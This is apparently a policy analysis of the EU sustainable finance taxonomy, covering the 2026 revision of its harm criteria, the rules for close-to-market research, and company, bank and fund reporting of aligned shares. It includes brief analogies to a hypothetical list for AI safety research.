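The most important change removes the "no suitable alternative" condition. Under the draft, the solar panel maker would no longer have to show that lead-free solder is unsuitable. It would have to handle the lead as the law requires and consider at the design stage whether using less would be practical. For substances that already need authorisation under REACH, lawful use would be enough.

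The draft also changes the opening words. The current text forbids an activity that "leads to" the manufacture, sale or use of a listed substance, while the draft forbids one that "consists in" it. The new wording seems narrower, because an activity can lead to a supplier using a chemical without consisting in that use.

The European Commission also wanted to drop the chemicals test for activities whose operators lack the necessary information, such as some transport and services. A haulage company, for instance, has little way of knowing every substance in the lorries it buys. The manufacturer can find out more easily, although it may have to ask hundreds of suppliers.

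### Screening first

The drafts reorganised another common DNSH test, on adaptation to climate change. Nearly every activity has to pass this test, which asks whether heat, floods or other climate hazards could damage the activity itself. Mondaq sets out the proposed steps:

1. The company screens the activity for hazards that could significantly affect it during its expected lifetime.
2. If it finds any, it assesses those risks in detail, using weather data or climate projections.
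3. It draws up a plan that explains the possible ways to reduce the risks.
4. For a new activity or newly built assets, it puts the chosen measures in place before operations start. Existing activities have more flexibility.

A battery factory on high ground far from the coast could rule out sea-level rise in the initial screening. It might still need a detailed assessment of heatwaves, because its drying rooms have to stay within a narrow temperature range. The company pays for a detailed assessment only of the risk that matters to it, and a company with no serious risks can stop after the screening.

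The approach depends on honest screening, because a company that overlooks a hazard in the first step never reaches the assessment that might have revealed it. This weakness is tolerable for adaptation, because the damage would be to the company's own factory, which gives the company good reason to look carefully. It has less reason to do so when its chemicals harm other people.

The drafts would waive the adaptation test for vehicles, ships and other mobile assets, on the grounds that nobody can assess the climate risks everywhere these assets might go. They would keep the test for factories and transport infrastructure, which have fixed locations.

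### Existing permits as proof

Companies had also complained that they had to prove the same thing twice, once to an environmental regulator and again for the taxonomy. The drafts let them use the regulator's documents for several DNSH tests. A valid permit could show that a factory's emissions are within the levels that the best available techniques achieve. For biodiversity, a company would need an environmental impact assessment only if EU law already required one.

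A permit is often better evidence than a company's own report. The official who issues it has usually examined the site, and the auditor of a sustainability report would rarely know as much about the local river. The official can also attach conditions to the permit and withdraw it if the operator breaks them.

A registration or notification is weaker proof for water, because it may show only that the company told the authorities about its activity. The draft limits this route to activities that national rules cover, so the company still has standards to follow, but it can use the route without anyone having checked that it follows them.

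### The Platform's reply and the final acts

The Platform replied on 27 May 2026 with a briefing and two annexes that show the Commission's text alongside the Platform's proposed wording. According to Regulation Tomorrow, most of the Platform's changes concerned the climate criteria, especially for transport, manufacturing, buildings, energy and forestry. The Platform also recommended that the Commission link each criterion in its online taxonomy guide to the relevant laws and databases, and update its answers to frequently asked questions.

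These two general recommendations would make compliance cheaper without changing any standard. They could also help with chemicals. A public body could research alternatives to lead solder once and publish the findings in such a database, so that each solar company would not have to do the research itself. The "no suitable alternative" condition would then be much less burdensome, particularly for small manufacturers.

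The Commission had hoped to adopt the revision by the end of June, but adopted it on 26 November as two delegated acts. According to Business Quarter's *European Commission simplifies sustainable investment criteria* (2026), the acts revise the criteria for plastic packaging, electronics, water and waste, and adjust a requirement on gypsum in construction that companies had found hard to meet. In some cases companies can use existing permits as proof, according to Kommersant.

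The acts also remove the criteria for certain pharmaceutical manufacturing under the pollution objective, because the Commission concluded that they did not fit how the sector works. This relieves drug makers of the test, but because the list is closed, they also can no longer earn the label for that manufacturing under this objective.

Geothermal power stays on the list, but operators no longer have to meet the 100-gram threshold or calculate life-cycle emissions. The Commission said it made the change because emissions from geothermal power are far below that level. This is true of many plants, but some fields in Tuscany and western Turkey release a lot of carbon dioxide from the underground fluid. The change spares most operators a pointless calculation, but it also removes the only criterion that a few of them might have failed.

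As of early December 2026, Parliament and the Council are examining the acts. They have four months to object, until about the end of March 2027, or the end of May if they extend the period. If neither objects, the new criteria will apply from 1 January 2028, a year later than the March drafts had planned. Until then, the July 2025 version of Appendix C remains in force. Companies will first use the new criteria in reports on financial years that begin in 2027, though Kommersant reports that they may choose the old criteria for that year.

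### A usable test or a test of legality

The Commission says the revision makes the criteria easier to use without lowering their environmental ambition. Jones Day's *European Commission Planning to Amend the EU Taxonomy on Climate Issues*, a law firm's note on the March draft, also calls the revision a "usability-focused reform rather than a substantive policy shift". A critic could answer that the Commission has turned DNSH into a test of whether a company obeys the law.

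Much of the revision supports the Commission's account. For example, the draft removed references to technical standards that companies have to buy, unless a recognised European standards body had adopted them. That change seems unlikely to harm the environment. Screening also keeps the detailed adaptation assessment for the activities that need it.

The critic has the better argument on chemicals. In the March draft, each of the first six points of Appendix C repeats a prohibition from another EU law, along with that law's exceptions, so a manufacturer in the EU that obeys those laws passes all six. The seventh point, on other substances of very high concern, also takes its controlled conditions from existing law. It adds a duty to look for ways to avoid these substances but sets no minimum reduction, so two companies could make very different efforts and both pass.

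The old condition on alternatives could make a manufacturer change a product that was already legal. If the final act follows the draft, a company that uses lead solder and one that has paid to replace it can both pass, and investors won't be able to tell them apart by the label. This makes the test less ambitious, even if the condition was difficult to apply.

The criticism holds for only part of the DNSH test. EU nature law sometimes allows a project that damages a protected habitat if the developer compensates for the damage elsewhere. The March draft would still exclude such a project from the taxonomy, because replacing a habitat does not undo significant harm to it. The chemicals criteria also require more of a factory outside the EU, where European rules on production do not otherwise apply.

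A legal challenge to the simpler test would probably be difficult, since the General Court has already accepted harm criteria based on existing law. The choice is therefore one of policy. The July 2025 deletion removed a requirement that many companies could not realistically meet, though a narrower fix was available. The case for dropping the condition on alternatives is weaker, because the candidate list is short and suppliers already have to disclose the substances on it. The Commission could have made that condition easier to prove before dropping it.

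An AI safety list with a demanding harm test would cost small research groups more, relative to their size, than large developers. If an outside assessment costs $100,000, it would take a tenth of a $1 million annual budget but a ten-thousandth of a $1 billion one. A short screening could spare low-risk work the full assessment, and a public body could assess common research methods once so that each group doesn't have to. The screening should depend on the risk of the work rather than the size of the group, because a team of three can publish a technique for removing a model's safeguards.

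## Research and development: how the taxonomy treats unfinished technology

Makers of solar panels and batteries struggled to provide the required evidence about products they were already selling. A research project has even less evidence to offer, because its product may never work. The taxonomy still admits some research, under activity 9.1 of the Climate Delegated Act, "Close to market research, development and innovation". The entry covers work on technology that cuts greenhouse gas emissions, but only if the technology has already worked in realistic conditions, which excludes most early science. This entry is the taxonomy's closest counterpart to AI safety research.

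### What activity 9.1 requires

Research does not cut emissions by itself, so the Commission classes it as an enabling activity. To qualify under the European Commission's 2021 criteria, a project must meet these main conditions:

- It is dedicated to cutting, avoiding or removing emissions, and it serves at least one activity that has its own criteria in the act.
- The technology has shown that it can do this in a "relevant environment", which corresponds to at least level 6 on a scale of technology readiness.
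- The results enable the activity it serves to meet the criteria for a substantial contribution, while respecting the criteria on significant harm.
- It aims to bring to market something that is not yet on sale and should have lower life-cycle emissions than the best technology that is.
- If the technology already lets an activity meet its criteria, the research looks for an equally clean or cleaner version with a significant new advantage, such as a lower cost.

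The last two conditions can conflict. A solar panel that costs half as much as today's best panel, with the same emissions, has the kind of advantage the last condition describes. But a strict verifier could reject it because its life-cycle emissions are no lower than those of the best technology on sale.

The word "dedicated" also limits which research qualifies. A better temperature sensor might help a wind farm, a car factory and a gas field, but research on it would probably not qualify unless the company designed the sensor for a listed activity.

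Research can serve another enabling activity, such as an electricity grid. For example, a better cable improves the grid, which then delivers more wind power. The research has to either substantially cut the emissions of both the grid and the activities that depend on it, or make them substantially more practical and affordable.

Such indirect benefits are hard to rank. When the Commission chose priorities for the taxonomy's four non-climate objectives, it ranked activities using data on their environmental impact and their potential to improve. This ranking did not include enabling activities, according to the Platform on Sustainable Finance's *Part A* (2022), and the Commission invited the Platform to pick three or four for each objective.

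### The readiness scale

NASA developed technology readiness levels in the 1970s to judge whether a technology was mature enough for a space mission. The EU uses a version of the scale in its research programmes.

| Level | What the developers have done | Treatment under activity 9.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles | Not eligible |
| 2 | Formulated a concept for using them | Not eligible |
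| 3 | Shown by experiment that the concept can work | Not eligible |
| 4 | Validated the technology in a laboratory | Not eligible |
| 5 | Validated it in a relevant environment | Not eligible |
| 6 | Demonstrated it in a relevant environment | The company makes a simplified estimate of life-cycle emissions and shows a patent or permit |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment | As for level 6 |
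| 8 | Completed the technology and qualified it through tests | The company makes a full life-cycle calculation and an independent third party verifies it |
| 9 | Proved it in actual use | As for level 8, if the product is not yet on the market |

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Annex A*, a government guide to the scale, gives testing in a simulated operational environment as an example of level 6. Level 7 requires testing an actual prototype in real use, for instance in a vehicle.

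Level 6 is a fairly late starting point. The European Science-Media Hub's *Technological and commercial readiness* groups levels 4 to 6 as development and demonstration, so the taxonomy admits only the last level of that stage. Export control rules set their limit for basic science much earlier. According to *Technology Readiness Level (TRL)*, a guide from Finland's Aalto University, they generally count levels 1 and 2 as basic science, decide levels 3 and 4 case by case, and count nothing above level 4. A level 5 project is therefore too applied to be basic science under export control rules, but too early for the taxonomy.

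The boundary between levels 5 and 6 is also blurred, since "validated" and "demonstrated" differ only in degree. Activity 9.1 does not require an outsider to confirm the level. A company at level 5 has a reason to claim level 6 so that its research becomes eligible, and a company at level 8 has a reason to claim level 7 to avoid the independent verification.

The patent or permit is only a partial safeguard. Either document must come with information on how far the technology could reduce emissions, and a patent must be no more than ten years old. But a patent examiner mainly checks whether an invention is new and not obvious, and doesn't test claims about emissions. The Commission also requires these documents only "where applicable", and doesn't explain what a project with neither should do.

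### A pilot plant for low-carbon cement

Cement kilns release carbon dioxide both from the fuel they burn and from the limestone they heat. The limestone accounts for more than half of the total, so switching to a cleaner fuel cuts emissions by less than half.

Suppose a company has built a pilot kiln that keeps the gas from the limestone separate from the fuel's exhaust, which makes it easier to capture and store. The kiln is a tenth of commercial size and has run for six months on ordinary limestone from a quarry. The company would work through activity 9.1 roughly as follows:

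1. The research is dedicated to cutting emissions, and six months of operation with real materials is good evidence for level 6. The project is eligible.
2. Cement manufacture has its own criteria in the act, so the research serves a listed activity.
3. The company shows that a cement works with the new kiln would meet those criteria without breaching the harm tests.
4. It compares the kiln's expected life-cycle emissions with those of the best kiln on sale, using public or market information. The electricity needed to capture the gas counts against the new kiln.
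5. Cement is a transitional activity, so the company must also meet an extra condition for heavy industry, explained below.
6. It makes its simplified estimate of life-cycle emissions and produces the permit for the pilot site, with information on the possible reduction.
7. It evaluates and addresses the risks that the new kiln could pose to water, ecosystems and the other objectives, and checks whether climate hazards could affect it.

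The company can meet the extra condition in two ways. The first is to aim for emissions 30% below a benchmark from the EU's carbon market, which reflects the most efficient 10% of installations in 2016 and 2017. The benchmark for clinker, the material that comes out of the kiln, is roughly 700 kilograms of carbon dioxide per tonne, so the target is about 500. A project that saved 100 kilograms per tonne through better insulation would miss the target.

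The other option is to work on a "widely accepted" low-carbon technology, such as electrification, hydrogen or carbon capture. The pilot kiln qualifies this way without meeting the 30% target. This option is convenient for the company but less rigorous, because some carbon capture projects catch nearly all of the carbon dioxide and others much less. It also favours technologies that are already popular, since someone with an unusual idea for cement still has to aim for the 30% cut.

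If the pilot succeeds, the company might build a full-size kiln and reach level 8. It would then need a full life-cycle calculation by one of three recognised methods, checked by an independent verifier. Once the kiln was on sale, research on that design would no longer aim at something new to the market. A cement works that bought the kiln would apply the ordinary cement criteria.

### A laboratory study of a new catalyst

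Suppose a small company is testing a catalyst for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen. In a glass cell, the catalyst has run for 200 hours and uses 10% less electricity than the best one on sale. The act has criteria for making hydrogen, and the research is dedicated to making it more cleanly. If the catalyst works in a factory, it might save more carbon than the cement kiln.

A successful laboratory test reaches only level 4, so the study still does not fit the description of activity 9.1 and is not even eligible.

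Even without the readiness threshold, the company would struggle with the life-cycle comparison. Suppose making enough catalyst for one factory releases 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and using it saves one tonne a month. If the catalyst lasts five years, it saves 60 tonnes, for a net benefit of 40. If it wears out after a year, it saves only 12 tonnes, less than was released in making it. A test of 200 hours, a little over eight days, cannot show whether the catalyst will last one year or five.

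### Why level 6, and an exception

The threshold most likely exists because a benefit becomes measurable at about this point. An engineer can scale up the pilot kiln's fuel bills and gas readings, with some error, but an estimate for the catalyst would consist mostly of assumptions.

The threshold also limits greenwashing. Almost any energy laboratory can claim that its work might cut emissions one day, and it may take a decade to check. Without the threshold, an oil company could report a small project on fuel from algae as green every year and never build a plant. The threshold also has a legal argument behind it, since an enabling activity must "directly" enable others, and a laboratory result usually needs several more projects before it leads to a working factory.

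These reasons are good, but the Commission did not apply them consistently. The next entry, activity 9.2, covers research on direct air capture (removing carbon dioxide from the open air) and admits projects from level 1. If, instead of a catalyst, the small company were testing a material that absorbs carbon dioxide from the air, its laboratory work could qualify. The company would only have to show that the technology has the "potential" to reduce net emissions after it reaches the market.

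Direct air capture has a clearer purpose than most technologies, since a machine that removes carbon dioxide has few other uses. That makes it harder to pass off ordinary product development as climate research. The benefit is no easier to measure, though, because capture machines need a lot of energy, and one that ran on coal power might release more carbon dioxide than it removed.

The required evidence is also a poor fit for early research. The European Commission used the same wording for both entries, so a direct air capture project at level 1 must show a patent or a permit for a demonstration site, "where applicable". At that level, researchers have only observed basic principles, so they will rarely have an invention to patent or a site that needs a permit.

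### What the threshold leaves out

Early research is the largest exclusion, but the other conditions also exclude some mature work. The closed list also applies to research, so a project does not qualify if the activity it serves has no criteria. The 2021 act had no criteria for livestock farming, so research on a feed additive that reduced methane from cows could not qualify under activity 9.1, even after years of farm trials.

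Failed projects are another problem, because the 2021 text requires the results of the research to enable another activity to meet its criteria. If the pilot kiln cracks after a month and the company explains why, other cement makers can avoid the same expensive mistake, but no cement works has become cleaner. Read literally, the condition also requires the company to know the outcome before it can report the research as aligned, which is difficult for a five-year project.

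These gaps are tolerable in a disclosure system, because universities and public funders pay for much early research and can do so whether or not it has a green label. The gaps would matter more in a tax credit.

### The 2026 revision

The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2026), would keep the threshold at level 6 but move it from the activity's description to its criteria. The catalyst study would then become eligible, though still not aligned. A company with large laboratories could therefore report a big increase in eligible research without changing any of its work.

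The draft would also relax the condition on results, so that the company would have to expect the research to help rather than show that it does. This would solve the timing problem for long projects. The research would only need to help the activity it serves meet "at least one" of the criteria for a substantial contribution. If that activity already met them, the research could improve its reliability or market penetration, as well as its cost. However, the product would still need lower life-cycle emissions than the best technology on sale, so the cheaper solar panel would remain a doubtful case.

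All the separate harm tests for activity 9.1 would disappear, but the research would still have to respect the harm criteria of the activity it serves. The company would no longer assess the same risks twice for the cement kiln. Direct air capture would keep most of its harm tests.

The rules would become stricter in one respect. At level 8 and above, companies would have to calculate life-cycle emissions with the EU's Product Environmental Footprint method, instead of choosing between three methods as they can now. A single method makes results easier to compare, but companies that have already used another one would have to redo their calculations.

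It is unclear how much of this is in the acts the Commission adopted in November. Business Quarter's summary of them does not mention research.

There appear to be no published figures on how many companies use activity 9.1. Such figures might understate the amount of research anyway, because companies can report some research spending under the activity it supports. It is therefore hard to tell whether the entry has encouraged any research or only given companies another item to report.

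An AI safety list with a similar threshold would include tools that have already worked in realistic conditions, such as a monitor that has caught harmful actions by a working AI system. It would exclude much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Much of this research consists of theory or experiments on small models, so it has no finished product to compare with one already in use. Some of the most useful studies may also have negative results, such as showing that a widely trusted safety method fails. The threshold would favour work close to release, which developers already have more commercial reason to fund. Legislators who want to support earlier work could give it a separate entry, as the Commission did for direct air capture. That entry should describe the research questions and methods that qualify, and funding under it should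 go to work that researchers have done and published, whether or not it succeeded.

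## Company and fund reports: what happened to greenwashing

Companies decide for themselves whether their activities meet the taxonomy's criteria, and no official approves the result before they publish it. Banks and funds then use the companies' figures in their own reports. Whether the taxonomy has reduced greenwashing depends on how accurate these reports are and what investors do with them.

### Three figures for each company

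A company reports the aligned shares of its turnover, capital expenditure (capex) and operating expenditure (opex). The turnover figure covers what the company sells now. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as factories, so it gives some idea of what the company will sell later. The opex figure covers only certain running costs, mainly maintenance, repairs and research costs that accountants don't treat as investment.

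The taxonomy-aligned shares of a company's turnover, capital expenditure (capex) and operating expenditure can differ a great deal. Suppose a power company earns €900 million from coal and €100 million from wind, and puts €400 million of its €500 million capex into new wind farms. If all its wind business is aligned, the company reports 10% of turnover and 80% of capex. Both figures are true, but an advertisement that mentioned only the capex figure would mislead readers.

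Capex can also include things a company buys for its own use. A supermarket chain that puts qualifying solar panels on its roofs can count the cost, although selling groceries is not in the taxonomy. This helps explain why capex usually has the highest aligned share. The accounting firm EY (2026) read the 2024 reports of 332 listed companies in 20 European countries and found average aligned shares of 16% for capex, 12% for opex and 10% for turnover. Each company counts equally in these averages, whatever its size.

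Companies can report low alignment for different reasons. Among vehicle makers and transport companies, 70% of turnover was eligible on average but only 11% was aligned, so most of their turnover came from listed activities that either failed the taxonomy's tests or lacked proof of passing them. For consumer goods companies, only 2% of turnover was eligible, because the taxonomy has few entries for what they make.

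### How much investment is aligned

Companies have invested €1.2 trillion in taxonomy-aligned activities since 2021, including over €320 billion in 2025, according to Commission figures in The Brussels Times' *EU reports €1.2 trillion in sustainable finance as energy leads investments* (2026). Energy received the largest share, mainly through electricity companies.

The European Commission has published several averages for the same years. The table combines figures from its November 2025 factsheet, *The EU Taxonomy’s uptake on the ground*, with the newer figures reported by Sustainability Online and The Brussels Times.

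| Year | Aligned capex | Average share, companies with any eligible capex (2025 factsheet) | Average share, companies with any aligned capex (2025 factsheet) | Average share, reporting companies (2026 figures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €191 billion | 19.2% | 27.14% | – |
| 2023 | €278 billion | 22.5% | 30.21% | 24.43% |
| 2024 | €273 billion | 22.7% | 31.03% | 25.29% |
| 2025 | over €320 billion (2026 figures) | – | – | 28.58% |

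The two sets of figures are inconsistent. The amounts in the table add up to about €1.06 trillion, well short of €1.2 trillion, and the newer averages for 2023 and 2024 are higher than the old ones. The Commission has probably revised its data or widened its coverage. Comparing the old 22.7% for 2024 with the new 28.58% for 2025 therefore gives a rise of nearly six percentage points, although the newer series rose by little more than three.

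The Commission's 22.7% appears to give more weight to companies that invest more. The Commission also reports that in 2024, 659 companies had some aligned capex, with an average share of 31.03%, and another 644 had eligible capex but none that was aligned. If all 1,303 companies counted equally, the average would be 15.7%, almost the same as EY's 16%. So about 23% of the money was aligned, but the average company's share was about 16%.

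National figures use a different denominator, total corporate investment, which includes many companies that do not report. That is why the Netherlands could rank first in 2025 with an aligned share of 20.2%, below the 28.58% average for all reporting companies. The European Commission put aligned capex at 6.6% of all EU investment in 2024. This is slightly too high, because the aligned amount includes companies in Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

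### The green asset ratio

A bank's main taxonomy figure is its green asset ratio, the share of its covered assets that finances aligned activities. The bank assesses the project itself when a loan has a specific purpose, such as building a wind farm, but uses the borrower's figures for a general loan. If a bank makes a general loan of €100 million to a company that reports 30% aligned turnover, it counts €30 million as green by turnover. If the company should have reported 20%, the bank overstates its green lending by €10 million without having done anything wrong.

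In 2024 the average ratio was 2.8%, with €816 billion of aligned assets out of about €28 trillion. It was this low partly because, under the rules at the time, the denominator contained many assets that a bank could not count as green, whatever they financed. These included most loans to small companies, which did not have to publish taxonomy figures, as well as cash and derivatives, for which alignment has no real meaning.

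Consider a bank with €100 billion of covered assets:

| Assets | Amount | Amount the bank can count as aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies that publish taxonomy figures | €30 billion | €6 billion |
| Loans to companies that don't | €50 billion | €0 |
| Cash, derivatives and similar assets | €20 billion | €0 |

The bank's green asset ratio is 6%. Suppose its smaller borrowers are just as green as the large ones, so that a fifth of the money lent to them also finances activities that would meet the criteria. The bank would then have €16 billion of green loans out of €80 billion, or 20%, more than three times the ratio it reports. A bank that lends mainly to small local businesses would therefore look worse than one that lends to large companies, even if their borrowers were equally green.

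The rules that took effect in January 2026 remove the second and third rows from the denominator, according to EY's *EU Sustainability Developments* (2026). With the same loans, the bank now reports €6 billion out of €30 billion, or 20%. That figure is about right if the small companies are as green as the large ones. If none of the small companies' business is green, only 7.5% of the bank's lending is, and the new ratio overstates the green share. The new rules make the ratio more consistent, but it now covers less than a third of this bank's assets.

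The real figures are just as sensitive to the choice. Banks held €7.4 trillion of eligible assets in 2024, so the €816 billion was about 11% of the assets that could have been aligned.

### False claims and weak criteria

People use the word "greenwashing" for two problems with the taxonomy. A company may report an activity as aligned when the activity fails one of the tests. Or critics may think the criteria are so weak that even an accurate report misleads.

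Suppose an energy company reports a gas plant as aligned with the taxonomy although its managers never approved the required plan for changing fuel. The report is false, and a competent auditor should notice. If the plant meets every condition, the report is true and the auditor has to accept the company's figure. Someone who thinks fossil gas isn't green then has a complaint against the Commission.

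Most of the public accusations of greenwashing over gas, bioenergy and airliners have been about weak criteria, which even perfect auditing would not fix. Stricter criteria would not stop false claims, and might encourage them if the criteria were hard to check.

### Checks on companies' claims

EY found that 286 of the 332 companies in its sample obtained an auditor's assurance on their 2024 taxonomy figures. The number rose sharply from the previous year, after the EU made assurance mandatory for companies under its new reporting directive. Only six obtained "reasonable" assurance, in which the auditor tests the evidence thoroughly and states that the figures are right. The other 280 had "limited" assurance, in which the auditor does less testing and reports only that it found no sign of a serious error. An auditor can give limited assurance after asking about a company's procedures and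 looking at some documents, without recalculating a factory's emissions.

About 12% of the companies revised an eligible or aligned share they had published the year before. That was an improvement on the previous year, but investors would be alarmed if as many companies revised their profits. A revision is not in itself evidence of greenwashing, because it can raise or lower a figure, and the Commission was still publishing guidance in November 2024 on how to interpret the criteria.

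Readers often can't check the claims themselves, because only 61% of the companies explained how they had assessed both substantial contribution and significant harm. Some of the other 39% had no taxonomy-aligned activities to explain, so less than 39% made claims without fully explaining them.

Many companies claim no alignment. In EY's sample, 51% reported zero aligned turnover and 43% zero aligned capex, the latter up from 36% a year earlier. ISS-Corporate's *What the EU Taxonomy Is Revealing About Corporate Transition Readiness*, which covers nearly 1,700 European companies, also found that just over half reported zero on both measures. A company that wanted to use the taxonomy for greenwashing would be unlikely to report zero. The zeros fit better with the complaints about the cost of proving alignment. Some have a simpler cause, since 69 of EY's companies reported that they did not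 meet the minimum safeguards, which rules out alignment for all of a company's activities.

The zeros reveal nothing about the companies that report high shares, however, and those companies have the most to gain from exaggerating.

EY also found that the substantial contribution criteria were the main obstacle to alignment across sectors. This seems to conflict with what companies told the Commission, since they often said the main problem was the harm test. Companies may complain most about the test that takes the most paperwork, even when they fail a different one. If EY is right, the simpler harm criteria will raise aligned shares by less than companies hope.

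EY and ISS-Corporate both worked from published reports, which are good for measuring what companies claim but poor for finding out whether the claims are true. To check the claims, a reviewer would have to pick a sample of aligned activities, obtain the life-cycle calculations, permits and supplier declarations behind them, and apply the criteria again. National market supervisors are best placed to do this because they can demand documents from listed companies. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates them, has kept sustainability reporting among its enforcement priorities for 2026, according to *EU financial regulator tells firms to focus on sustainability reporting* (Prickett, 2026). ESMA emphasises how companies decide which sustainability issues are important enough to report. A supervisor could examine that closely without finding out whether a particular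 battery factory meets the taxonomy's criteria.

### What sustainable funds hold

Since 2021, EU law has divided funds with environmental or social aims into two main classes, named after articles of the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR). An Article 8 fund promotes environmental or social characteristics, while an Article 9 fund has sustainable investment as its objective. Legislators intended the classes to determine what a fund must disclose, but in practice they became what the law firm Proskauer calls a "quasi-labelling regime", with Article 9 as the greener label.

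The European Commission reports that investors held an average of 3% of their assets in taxonomy-aligned activities in 2024 (the "green investment ratio"), or €229.5 billion out of about €7.3 trillion. The average covers more than funds sold as sustainable, so it can't show whether those funds are greener than others. It is more useful as a baseline, because a fund with 3% of its money in aligned activities is no greener than average by this measure, even if its name suggests otherwise.

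A fund that bought ordinary large companies would struggle to go far above that baseline. In EY's sample, the average aligned share of turnover was 32% for power companies, 16% for manufacturers and 14% for construction and real estate, which were among the most aligned sectors. A fund split equally between average companies from these three sectors would reach about 21%. One that bought mainly software, medicines and consumer goods would be close to zero.

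A low aligned share is therefore weak evidence of a false claim, particularly because the fund rules define "sustainable investment" separately. Their definition includes social aims, and an investment can meet it without passing the taxonomy's technical screening criteria. A manager can truthfully state that 80% of a fund is in sustainable investments and 5% is taxonomy-aligned. The second number would surprise most savers, but the gap arises because two laws define similar terms differently.

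A fairer test would compare funds sold as sustainable with ordinary funds that invest in the same regions and sectors. A researcher would multiply each holding's share of the fund by the company's reported aligned share and add up the results. If the sustainable funds came to 6% and the ordinary ones to 5%, the "sustainable" label would be a poor guide to taxonomy alignment, even if every report was accurate. The researcher would also have to decide how to treat companies that publish no figures, since counting them as zero would repeat the problem with the green asset ratio.

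### Financing costs and investment

The Commission treats the growth in aligned investment as evidence that the taxonomy works. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, said the €742 billion of aligned capex from 2022 to 2024 "demonstrates that companies are using the Taxonomy to guide and showcase" their investments (Eunews (2025)). The figures are much stronger evidence that companies use the taxonomy to showcase their investments than to guide them, because they don't show what companies would have invested without it.

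Some of the growth also came from more companies reporting. Aligned capex rose by 46% between 2022 and 2023, but the number of companies reporting any rose by 24%, from 581 to 718. The average per reporting company rose by only 18%, before allowing for inflation. Some of the companies added in 2023 may have started green projects that year, but others had probably learned how to document projects they already had. In 2024, fewer companies reported aligned capex, and the total fell by €5 billion.

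The investment is also concentrated in a few key sectors, according to the Platform on Sustainable Finance (2025). The Commission reports that 437 companies that had reported aligned capex in each of the three years made 90% of the 2024 investment by value. Electricity companies have many reasons to build wind farms and grids, including carbon prices, subsidies and customers who want clean power. The taxonomy may be another reason, but the totals don't show its separate effect.

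Data on individual companies have a similar problem. CDP's *2023 EU Taxonomy Report*, from a non-profit that collects companies' environmental data, covers about 600 companies. The roughly 300 that had set science-based targets for cutting emissions had a higher share of their capital spending aligned with the taxonomy. But a company that has already decided to cut its emissions is likely both to set a target and to build cleaner factories, so the comparison does not show that either the target or the taxonomy changed its plans.

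The taxonomy could move investment by making green projects cheaper to finance. Eurosif (2025), an association that promotes sustainable investment, states that sustainable companies attract cheaper capital. This may well be true, but "sustainable" is broader than "taxonomy-aligned", and such companies may also be better managed or less exposed to carbon prices, which could explain the cheaper capital. Zachmann's estimate of the interest saving for green projects comes to €1,000 to €20,000 a year on a €10 million loan, which might not pay for an outside verifier.

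Bonds may be a better sign of demand. The European Green Bond Standard, which is voluntary and covers bonds that finance aligned activities, began to apply in December 2024. The Brussels Times reports that companies and public bodies issued €21 billion of these bonds in 2025 and another €39 billion by 7 October 2026. Borrowers evidently think the label is worth having, but they could have financed many of the same projects with ordinary bonds, and the volume issued is no evidence that they paid less interest.

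Researchers could measure the taxonomy's effect by studying changes to the list. For example, they could compare how investment changed in the activities the Commission added in 2023 with how it changed in similar activities it left out. If investment rose faster in the added activities, that would be fairly good evidence that the taxonomy had an effect, provided that no subsidy or other rule changed at the same time. To measure the effect on interest rates, researchers would need to compare loans to companies just above and just below a threshold. The aggregate figures can't replace either comparison, and they don't prove that the taxonomy has had no effect.

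### The reporting changes of 2025 and 2026

The EU has meanwhile reduced how much companies must report, and the changes make it harder to follow the figures over time.

Parliament and the Council agreed in December 2025 to limit mandatory sustainability reporting, which includes the taxonomy figures, to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Total reported aligned investment may hardly change, because large companies make most of it. The green asset ratio will change more, because loans to companies that no longer have to report drop out of the denominator.

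Under the new materiality threshold, companies that still report need not assess activities that together make up less than 10% of their turnover. The same threshold applies separately to capex and opex. EY gives the example of a company with five business lines that bring in 3%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 80% of its turnover. It could skip any two of the three smallest.

Skipping activities doesn't inflate a company's aligned share, because their turnover stays in the denominator. But a company could assess a small wind business and skip a small oil business, which would then appear as "not assessed" instead of "not aligned". In its explanatory notes, the Commission tells companies not to deliberately choose harmful activities to skip. Companies also have to disclose the size and sector of what they skipped, but it would be difficult to prove that a company chose the oil business deliberately.

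The threshold could also raise the published averages without any new investment. Suppose two companies each invest €100 million. The first has 40% aligned capex. The second has 6% eligible capex, none of it aligned, so average alignment among companies with any eligible capex is 20%. If the second company uses the threshold to leave out its 6%, it reports no eligible capex and drops out of the calculation, and the average rises to 40%. The Commission will have to adjust for this if it wants to compare years, especially because companies could choose between the old and new rules for 2025 and need not recalculate their 2024 figures.

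The standard tables are shorter too. They no longer have columns for the harm test and the minimum safeguards, though companies must still explain their assessments in the text. The separate tables for gas and nuclear power, which the Commission had cited in 2022 as a protection for investors, are gone. A company's gas activities can still appear in its ordinary list of activities. A bank now reports four figures on gas and nuclear power for each of its ratios, down from 166.

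Companies now publish the aligned share of their eligible business as well as of their whole business, and careless readers could mistake the first figure for the second. A company with 10% eligible and 8% aligned turnover can report that 80% of its eligible turnover is aligned.

Banks and other financial firms can stop publishing detailed taxonomy figures until the end of 2027 if they state that they do not claim their activities are linked to the taxonomy. This is honest, because a firm that opts out also gives up the label. But the banks that keep reporting will probably be those with better figures, so a rise in the average green asset ratio in 2026 or 2027 would be poor evidence that banks had become greener.

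### The advice on operating expenditure

Opex is the least popular of the three figures. The auditors' federation Accountancy Europe (2026) argues that research is the important part of it and that maintenance and repair costs are a greater burden to report. Banks and investors make little use of the figure, according to the federation's summary, *ESMA Consultation Paper on Technical Advice on selected KPIs*. Companies can already skip the assessment if opex is not important to their business model, but the law sets no threshold for that judgement.

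In March 2026 the Commission asked ESMA and the other EU financial supervisors for advice on simplifying the reporting rules. ESMA consulted between 1 July and 12 August and delivered its advice on 29 October in its *Final Report on Technical Advice on selected KPIs* (2026). One option in the consultation was to limit the opex figure to research and development, with a voluntary "OpEx+" figure for other costs. A company without significant research costs would not have to report opex.

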